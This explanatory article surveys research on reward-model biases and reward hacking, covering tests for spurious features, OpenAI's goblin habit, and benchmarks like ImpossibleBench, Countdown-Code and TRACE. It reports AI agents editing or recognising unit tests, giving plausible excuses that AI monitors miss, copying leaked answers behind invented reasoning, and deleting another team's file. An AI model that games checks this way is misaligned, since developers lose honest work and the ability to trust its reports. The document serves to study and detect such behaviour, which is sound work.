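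The best reply is that a spurious correlation need not be linear. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Let u be +1 if the user suggests A and −1 if the user suggests B, and let a be defined the same way for the chatbot's answer. The product u·a is +1 when the chatbot agrees with the user and −1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, u·a is uncorrelated with both u and a, so no weighted sum of u and a can detect agreement. But if users are right 80% of the time, so are answers that agree with them, and a reward model that can represent the product can improve its predictions by using it.

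Agreement is still spurious in this example, because changing the user's suggestion does not change which answer is correct. To test for the bias, one can change the suggestion, keep the question and the chatbot's answer the same, and see whether the score changes. *One Bias After Another* suggests that complex biases are hard to remove because spurious features correlate with quality and with one another. The causal account can therefore include these biases.

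The objection is stronger for rewards that are not learned from data. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true reward. By that definition, a reward model that favours padding and a check with only three test lists are both misspecified. Misspecification can come from spurious correlations, incomplete rules, or labellers who sincerely prefer something the designers do not want.

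### Causal for which goal?

The same feature can cause one outcome and not another. Padding an answer raises its score from a reward model and may make a labeller prefer it, but has no effect on the true reward. Experiments can establish each of these effects, but they cannot determine which outcome should be the standard. *One Bias After Another* can measure length bias only after adopting the standard that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. Someone who wanted short answers for their own sake would choose another standard and count different scores as biased.

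In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted lines, which would make colour the spurious feature, but the right goal if they wanted yellow things, which would make shape the spurious feature. Neither the training reward nor the agent's behaviour can show which feature was spurious, because colour and shape always appeared together in training.

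Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation can also depend on the goal chosen for training. InstructGPT, an early chatbot that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained mostly on innocent questions, for which informative answers were also harmless, and this would make the failure goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case the policy learned what was rewarded, and the error lay in the instructions to the labellers. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers, which would leave the question open.

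Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives that such disputes tend to confuse: the one the designers want, the one they build into the training score, and the one the system pursues in practice. Specification gaming, their term for exploiting a flawed reward, comes from a mismatch between the first two, and goal misgeneralisation from a mismatch between the last two.

Once someone has chosen the goal, the argument in *Beyond Reward Hacking* fully explains the case of a learned reward that favours a feature such as padding. It partly explains the CoinRun agent, which also followed a correlation that failed but had no faulty reward model to correct. When a check is incomplete, the argument correctly predicts that a policy will optimise the score at the expense of the task. However, the error comes from the gap in the check rather than from a spurious correlation, so making the reward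 ignore spurious features would not fix it. Removing spurious features from the reward model would give a reward-seeking policy a better target, but the policy would have reason to pursue that target only where it expected the grader's verdict to count.

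## How can one test which features a reward model responds to?

Comparing a reward model's average score for long answers with its average for short ones can show a length bias that does not exist. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, care made answers both longer and better, so 78% of the long answers were good, compared with 42% of the short ones. Suppose a reward model gives every good answer 1 point and every bad answer 0, whatever its length. Long answers will then average 0.78 and short ones 0.42, although padding or trimming an answer would not change its score. The comparison can also hide a real bias if the long answers in the sample happen to be worse than the short ones.

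Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write this comparison as

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

where R is the score and W is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. A larger sample makes the result more precise but does not remove the error. What a developer needs to know is the average treatment effect,

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the feature, identical in every other way. The data contain only one version of each answer, so someone has to write the other.

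### Rewriting each answer twice

In a counterfactual test, a researcher picks a feature and asks a language model to rewrite each answer so that only this feature changes. The researcher then scores both versions with the reward model and averages the differences. The test's main weakness is that the language model often changes other things too.

Reber and colleagues show the problem with a feature that should have no effect, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review, switching vowel openings to consonants and vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One misspelt review that began with "It" scored −7.6, while its rewrite, which began with "Great", scored −5.6. Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points, but the difference came from the spelling.

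Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, putting the original feature back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite of that review began with "It" again, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y with the feature set to w, the estimate for an answer that originally has the feature is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

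and for an answer that originally lacks it

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The RATE estimate is the average of δ over all the answers. Researchers can also average δ separately for answers that have the feature and answers that lack it, because removing a feature may have a different effect from adding it.

Suppose that being long adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Suppose also that the rewriter always tidies the formatting, which adds 1.0 on the first rewrite and nothing on later ones.

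| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3.0 | 3.5 (short) | 4.0 (long) | 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
| Short | 2.0 | 3.5 (long) | 3.0 (short) | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |

Comparing the original long and short answers gives a difference of 1.0, twice the true effect of 0.5. If three quarters of the answers are long, a single rewrite gives 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0 and does not detect the bias. RATE gives 0.5 regardless of the proportion of long answers.

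Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. The first condition would fail if the rewriter added useful facts whenever it lengthened an answer and cut them whenever it shortened one. RATE's estimate of the effect of length would then include the value of those facts. Giving clear instructions and checking the rewrites carefully reduce this risk, but Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective.

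As they added more typos to the film reviews, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites became more and more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. They also tested a sentiment classifier, which should respond to how positive a review is, not how long it is. When they made the long reviews in the sample more likely to be positive, simple averages showed a growing effect of length. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, and the estimate from single rewrites drifted slightly below it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

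On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. But a small effect can still lead to a lot of padding, as the earlier calculation with WebGPT's figures showed. Reber and colleagues leave open how the effects they measure affect the behaviour of a trained chatbot.

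Testing a reward model alone cannot show whether its response to a feature is a mistake, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of the controlled pairs they made with RATE's double rewrites. The reward models and AI judges in their study chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. AI judges chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

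The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on many individual pairs. For example, if a reward model and a group of people each chose the sycophantic version in half of the pairs, their choices could still differ on every pair.

### Finding features that nobody thought to test

A counterfactual test only covers the feature the researcher chose. To find candidate features, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model answers with their scores and had it propose features that seemed more common in the high-scoring ones. They then made pairs of answers with and without each feature and measured the average difference in score. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for people, which version was better. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average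 score but Claude chose the version with it less than half the time. The language model then wrote variations on the most promising candidates, and the process repeated.

To limit the effect of unwanted changes, the researchers had both versions of an answer rewritten from the same original, and in later stages they used three rewriters from different companies. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Seventeen candidates reached the final test, which used prompts that were not part of the search, and 10 of them met a strict statistical standard for a bias.

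The strangest feature the search found was three spaces between words, which often raised the reward model's score. It found this by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed typos as a feature, then repeated words, both of which lowered the score. It then proposed extra spaces, which raised it. On questions about politics, triple spacing raised the average score by 0.41 during the search, while the judge preferred it only 3% of the time. The effect also appeared for most other conversational topics.

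The reward model had a more worrying bias on questions about events that never happened. It scored answers with invented details 2.52 points higher on average than answers without them, although the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model could raise its score by inventing details.

Some preferences depended on the type of prompt. Across 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Lists may well improve how-to guides, so an average over all prompts could hide both the preference and a good reason for it.

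People and language models also readily give wrong explanations for a score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. It tested each explanation in both directions, adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Requiring both scores to move as predicted guards against the tidying problem, because a rewriter that improves every answer it edits would raise the first score but not lower the second.

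For one reward model, only 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. A smaller language model that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests reached 48.4%. Some of its failures may be due to poor rewrites.

He and colleagues then collected explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, and identified six likely biases. These included preferences for answers that repeat the user's own details, for topics the user had not asked about, and for exact statements of confidence, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast when nothing in the question supports that range.

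### Changes that should not affect the ranking

Another kind of test makes changes that should not matter and checks whether the reward model still picks the better answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to a standard test set in which every prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one. Some changes follow a template, such as putting spaces around punctuation marks. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and errors from converting text to speech and back. The rest are specific to a subject, such as renaming the variables in code.

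Adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer is harmless but looks odd, so a slightly lower score might be fair. But if both answers get the same quotation marks, the reward model should still rank the better one first. Wu and colleagues therefore focused more on how often each model did this than on the scores themselves.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models and found that accuracy dropped substantially across models of different types and sizes. Accuracy usually fell furthest under deliberately misleading changes, often to below chance. One of these changes adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. Milder changes also lowered accuracy. Averaged over all the changes, the accuracy of a reward model they had trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary conversations, and from 86.6% to 65.9%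 on mathematics and coding.

In the mathematics questions, the format of the final result was a spurious feature. In the original test set, right answers always gave the result in a box, and wrong answers always gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The swap must have reversed the model's choice in at least 22% of pairs. The model still chose the right answer most of the time, so it was not relying on the format alone.

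Before the changes, one of the seven reward models that output a score directly was the most accurate. It lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a high standard ranking may partly reflect a good fit to the quirks of the test. Some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the scores a lot, which could still disrupt reinforcement learning because it uses the scores.

A reward model can pass these tests and still be biased. Paraphrasing usually leaves a long answer long and a short one short, so a reward model that always chose the longer answer would lose almost no accuracy. Changing the length of only one answer would reveal this bias.

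### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers can also search for features in a reward model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that represents an answer, the model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, w·h + b. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a few active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. If feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

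R ≈ Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c, where ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

and a researcher can read off roughly how many points each feature adds to a particular answer. To find out what a feature represents, the researcher looks at the texts that activate it most.

A LessWrong post, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, used this technique on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. It describes features for the phrase "I don't know", for web addresses, for thanks and for admissions that the user is right. The researchers tested these features by switching them off and by editing the text. An appropriate "I don't know" scored lower than an irrelevant statement about the capital of France. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling users that they were right. Switching off the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so other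 features must have contributed.

One reader of the post asked whether this method was any better than looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common and editing a few to check. The post did not compare the two methods, but its author replied that features can reveal an edit's side effects. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove the full stop at the end, which affects the score too.

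Sometimes an auditor has no access to the reward model, only to the chatbot before and after training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward in this case. They train a network to pick out the trained chatbot's answer from a set in which all the others come from the original chatbot. The idea follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give

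r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Answers that training made much more probable must therefore have had high rewards. In their experiments, the reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true scores.

Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to known examples of hacking. Their index for each feature is

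H = (average contribution on hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

and they flag a feature if it adds to the score of hacked answers and H is above 2. As an invented example, a feature for repetition might usually add 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but add 0.9 on hacked answers. Its index is 2.3. A feature for staying on topic might add 1.5 points on hacked answers but 1.4 on all answers, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its index is only 0.25, although it contributes more points.

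This index also compares averages, so a feature that merely accompanied the hack in the examples would get a high value too. A researcher would still have to change each flagged feature and see what happens. Training the chatbot to avoid the flagged features did reduce hacking, which is some evidence that Beigi and colleagues had found the right ones as a group. Their method also needs examples of hacking, so it cannot reveal a type of hack that nobody has noticed.

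### Biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* measured several biases in the same five reward models, including the one that favoured triple spacing. For the length test, the researchers had a language model attempt each school mathematics problem 100 times, then kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same language model expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers then used each reward model to compare the incorrect solution with both the concise and the wordy correct one.

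The table gives the results of this test, together with two others described below.

| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when concise | Chose the correct solution when wordy | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged (percentage points) | Agreed with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
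| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance with concise solutions, so its success with wordy ones came from the preference for length described earlier, not from skill at mathematics. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers think this overcorrected.

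Padding made these models more likely to rank a wrong solution above a right one, which is a fault. Giving the wordy version a lower score is not a fault in itself, because most readers would probably prefer the concise solution to one nearly three times as long. However, only the wordy solutions had gone through an extra rewrite, so part of the difference may come from other changes the rewriter made.

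For the second test, the researchers used four sets of questions and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong answer did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

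A reward model can reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but when the answer is wrong, the hedged copy is better because it warns the reader. Yet on the same mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged copy of a wrong answer 0.7% of the time. The other models also generally favoured plain wrong answers, although AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the hedged copy 62.6% of the time on one set of questions. A policy trained against most of these reward models could therefore raise its score by always sounding certain.

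To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a lack of knowledge could not explain any new errors. The models followed wrong suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time. DeBERTa followed wrong suggestions (63%) about as often as right ones (60%). AllenAI-Llama-8B followed nearly all the right suggestions, but also 58% of the wrong ones.

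The order of the options mattered too. When the researchers moved the correct answer to a mathematics question between positions A, B, C and D, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points. It favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first over the last. The size of the effect depended on the subject. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions on mathematics questions, but did not differ on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

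The study examined writing style without controlled pairs. It measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model by comparing the probability that model gave the text with the median for nine others. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was about 0.1, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

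The researchers conclude that style contaminates the rewards. But one language model's typical answers may also be better than another's, so these correlations, like differences in average scores, could reflect quality rather than style. Rewriting the same answer in several models' styles would be a stronger test.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Developers can also start from a chatbot's odd habit and work back to the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose even more with GPT-5.4.

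ChatGPT mentioned goblins especially often to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response. These figures don't establish what caused the mentions. The Nerdy setting's instruction to use language playfully explained part of the habit.

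To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how often an individual output with either word outscored one without, or by how much.

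Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, but the outputs may still differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the effect of goblins from the effect of playfulness by replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor about something else and scoring the answer again, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

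Training could have spread the goblins in either case. Let g be 1 for an output with a goblin and 0 for any other. The earlier formula for the effect of a little more optimisation then gives

d E_k[g] / dk = Cov_k(s, g)

where s is the score. The word becomes more common whenever the outputs that contain it tend to score higher, whatever the reason. A reward model can therefore pass a counterfactual test for some feature and still make that feature more common, if the policy's own outputs combine it with something that the reward model does favour.

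OpenAI rewarded the habit only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins without the instruction rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred. It also describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing the creatures became examples for later supervised training, which made the next model more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit.

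OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy setting but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

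## How can one test whether a model did the task or only passed the check?

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check called a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, determines the reward. An output can pass the check without doing the task, like the earlier sorting function that only stored the outputs for three test lists.

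A researcher can detect such shortcuts by changing something that breaks a shortcut but not a real solution, such as the lists the function has to sort. The researcher can also make the task impossible to complete honestly and see whether the model still passes the check.

### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. The model reads a description of each train and must write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" is a good rule. But a model can also write "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which states no rule. A verifier that only checks the label of each listed train accepts both answers.

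Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks the same answer a second time after renaming the objects in the task. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. A rule about red cars still works, while an answer that only lists trains by name fails because the names have changed. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The model answers only once, and nobody needs to see its reasoning or internal activity, so the method works on closed commercial models.

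The models trained with RLVR (Olmo 3 and the GPT-5 family) took shortcuts, while those trained without it, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Some shortcut answers openly listed the trains. Others had the form of a rule but named particular cars, so they looked much more like real solutions.

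Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find shortcuts. The numbers would also fit a model that first looks for a rule and uses a list when it can't find one.

These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them cannot show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one base model, changing only the verifier. One copy got its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the check with new names. In the copy trained on the ordinary check, a gap between the rewards from the two checks appeared midway through training and kept widening, while in the other copy it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the incomplete check caused the shortcuts in these puzzles, but Helff and colleagues did not test other kinds of reasoning.

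Renaming only catches answers that depend on names. Suppose the intended rule concerns red cars, but every eastbound train also happens to have a long car and no westbound train does. A rule about long cars would pass both checks. To expose it, one would need new trains that have a red car but no long car, or a long car but no red one.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from two existing sets of coding tasks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). They had a language model alter the unit tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong output, for example 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input.

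The main prompts told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore violated its instructions, and the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. To ensure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues discarded any that the original, correct repair still passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

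GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49%. Agents edited the tests or wrote programs that recognised a particular test or behaved differently when a test called them again.

These models are more than a year old, but the experiments also show that cheating rates depend heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting agents flag the task for a human and quit had a much larger effect there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Some models may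 therefore cheat largely because they have no other way to end the task.

Hiding the tests from agents brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write programs that recognised a test.

Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas in the train puzzles, models took shortcuts mostly on the harder levels. The two results are compatible. Listing trains takes little effort however complicated the real rule is, so a harder puzzle makes listing them more attractive than finding the rule. In a large software project, an agent may have to understand much of the code before it can cheat.

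ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, so it does not show how often the same model would cheat on a task it could solve. A pass is also not always a deliberate cheat. When agents could not see the tests, few passed, and most of those seem to have passed because they wrote programs broad enough to allow for unexpected tests.

Zhong and colleagues also used the known cheats to test AI monitors. Two Claude models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

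### Calculating the true reward

A third approach is to choose a task that a model can either solve honestly or cheat on, and whose true reward is easy to calculate. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game. Given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, for instance, a player could answer 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, whatever the files now contain. A model hacks the reward when it gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

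Khalifa and colleagues used this setup to study where hacking comes from. When they trained eight small models with RLVR alone, only two learned to hack. They then tried a common preparatory step, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer.

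After this preparation, models that had not hacked before began to hack within 100 steps of RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems. Those few examples had therefore caused Qwen's hacking, and a developer who filtered the data by test results alone would have kept them.

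They also tested the trained models on ordinary programming problems, with some tests visible to the models and others hidden. A genuine attempt at a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of a bug, so this pattern alone does not prove cheating. An AI judge looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among the programs that passed the visible tests, the share it classed as hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so these rates are less certain than those for the number game.

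Countdown-Code covers only simple, open cheating within a single answer. Every hack in it involves changing a file, so comparing the files before and after would catch them all. An agent that searches the web and uses many tools during a long task has other opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in more realistic tasks, where using one leaves a trace that can be detected automatically. The benchmark can also be used to test whether a warning in the prompt prevents hacks it does not describe. However, a count of planted hacks may miss hacks that the designers did not think of.

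### Cutting the reasoning short

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of cheating, but it may miss a model that copies a leaked answer and then writes a plausible derivation of it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test called TRACE for such cases. TRACE is based on the assumption that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to answer before it has done much reasoning.

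TRACE cuts the written reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average proxy reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Here is an invented example:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, honest model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reward, model with a leaked answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

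Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.27 for the honest model and 0.93 for the other, although both get full reward for their complete reasoning. Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before RLVR as the threshold and flag anything above it.

Researchers tested the method on models they had trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In others, the verifier also accepted any negative number. To find out which responses depended on a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

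The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a method flags every hack and nothing else. For a small model trained with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 on mathematics, while an AI monitor that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole without a prior description of it. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores, and a language model that compared the groups identified the disguised answers.

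The method would miss a hack that takes as much reasoning as the task, although such a hack might give a monitor more to read. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the monitor did better when the model had to do a calculation to recover the leaked answer. Multiple-choice questions are a problem because a model may guess the answer at once and add the reasoning afterwards. A model that keeps reasoning after it has honestly found the answer will also get a high score. If the original model already cheats, the threshold will be too high. Wang and colleagues also expect that a model trained to get low TRACE scores would learn hacks that work only with its full reasoning, but they did not test this.

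### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can also look for mistakes in the verifier before any model has trained on it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray's system generates wrong answers of various kinds, submits each to the verifier and to a stricter version of it, and records where the two disagree. The main measure is the false-positive rate,

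FPR = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers tested

Ray tested three deliberately faulty verifiers. The mathematics verifier accepted 83.2% of wrong answers, the software tool call verifier accepted 86.9%, and the code verifier accepted 55.7%. The strict versions accepted none. Ray added checks one at a time, which showed which repairs mattered most. For mathematics, requiring the model to mark its final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83.3% to 23.3%.

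A program that tried answers from a fixed pool and kept those that earned reward found these faults quickly, without access to the verifier's code. With the faulty mathematics verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only about 15% of its answers.

Ray also tested verifiers that developers already use. Math-verify, an open-source program, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but the model had not presented it as a final answer, so whether math-verify was wrong to accept them depends on what the task requires. A stricter verifier accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 correct answers. Another program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not read any of them, so it might have rejected correct calls in the same format too.

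The experiments are small, and the false-positive rates depend on which wrong answers the system generates, so a rate of 83% does not mean that 83% of a real model's mistakes would pass. The strict verifier may also have gaps, since a person has to think of each kind of mistake it checks for. But fuzzing takes few resources and can reveal faults before a model learns to exploit them.

### How often current models cheat

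The broadest recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

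The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures from InternetUA's news report on the same test, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
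| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The cheating rates for OpenAI's models of 76% in 2025 and 0.8% in 2026 can't be compared directly, because the first comes from impossible tasks and the second from ordinary ones.

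Other tests of recent models have found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The rate of honest success was 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits may have covered different models, but their lower rates could also be due to less careful checking.

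How two models compare also depends on the choice of tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates on another benchmark of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5.

### Changed aims or better-guarded tests?

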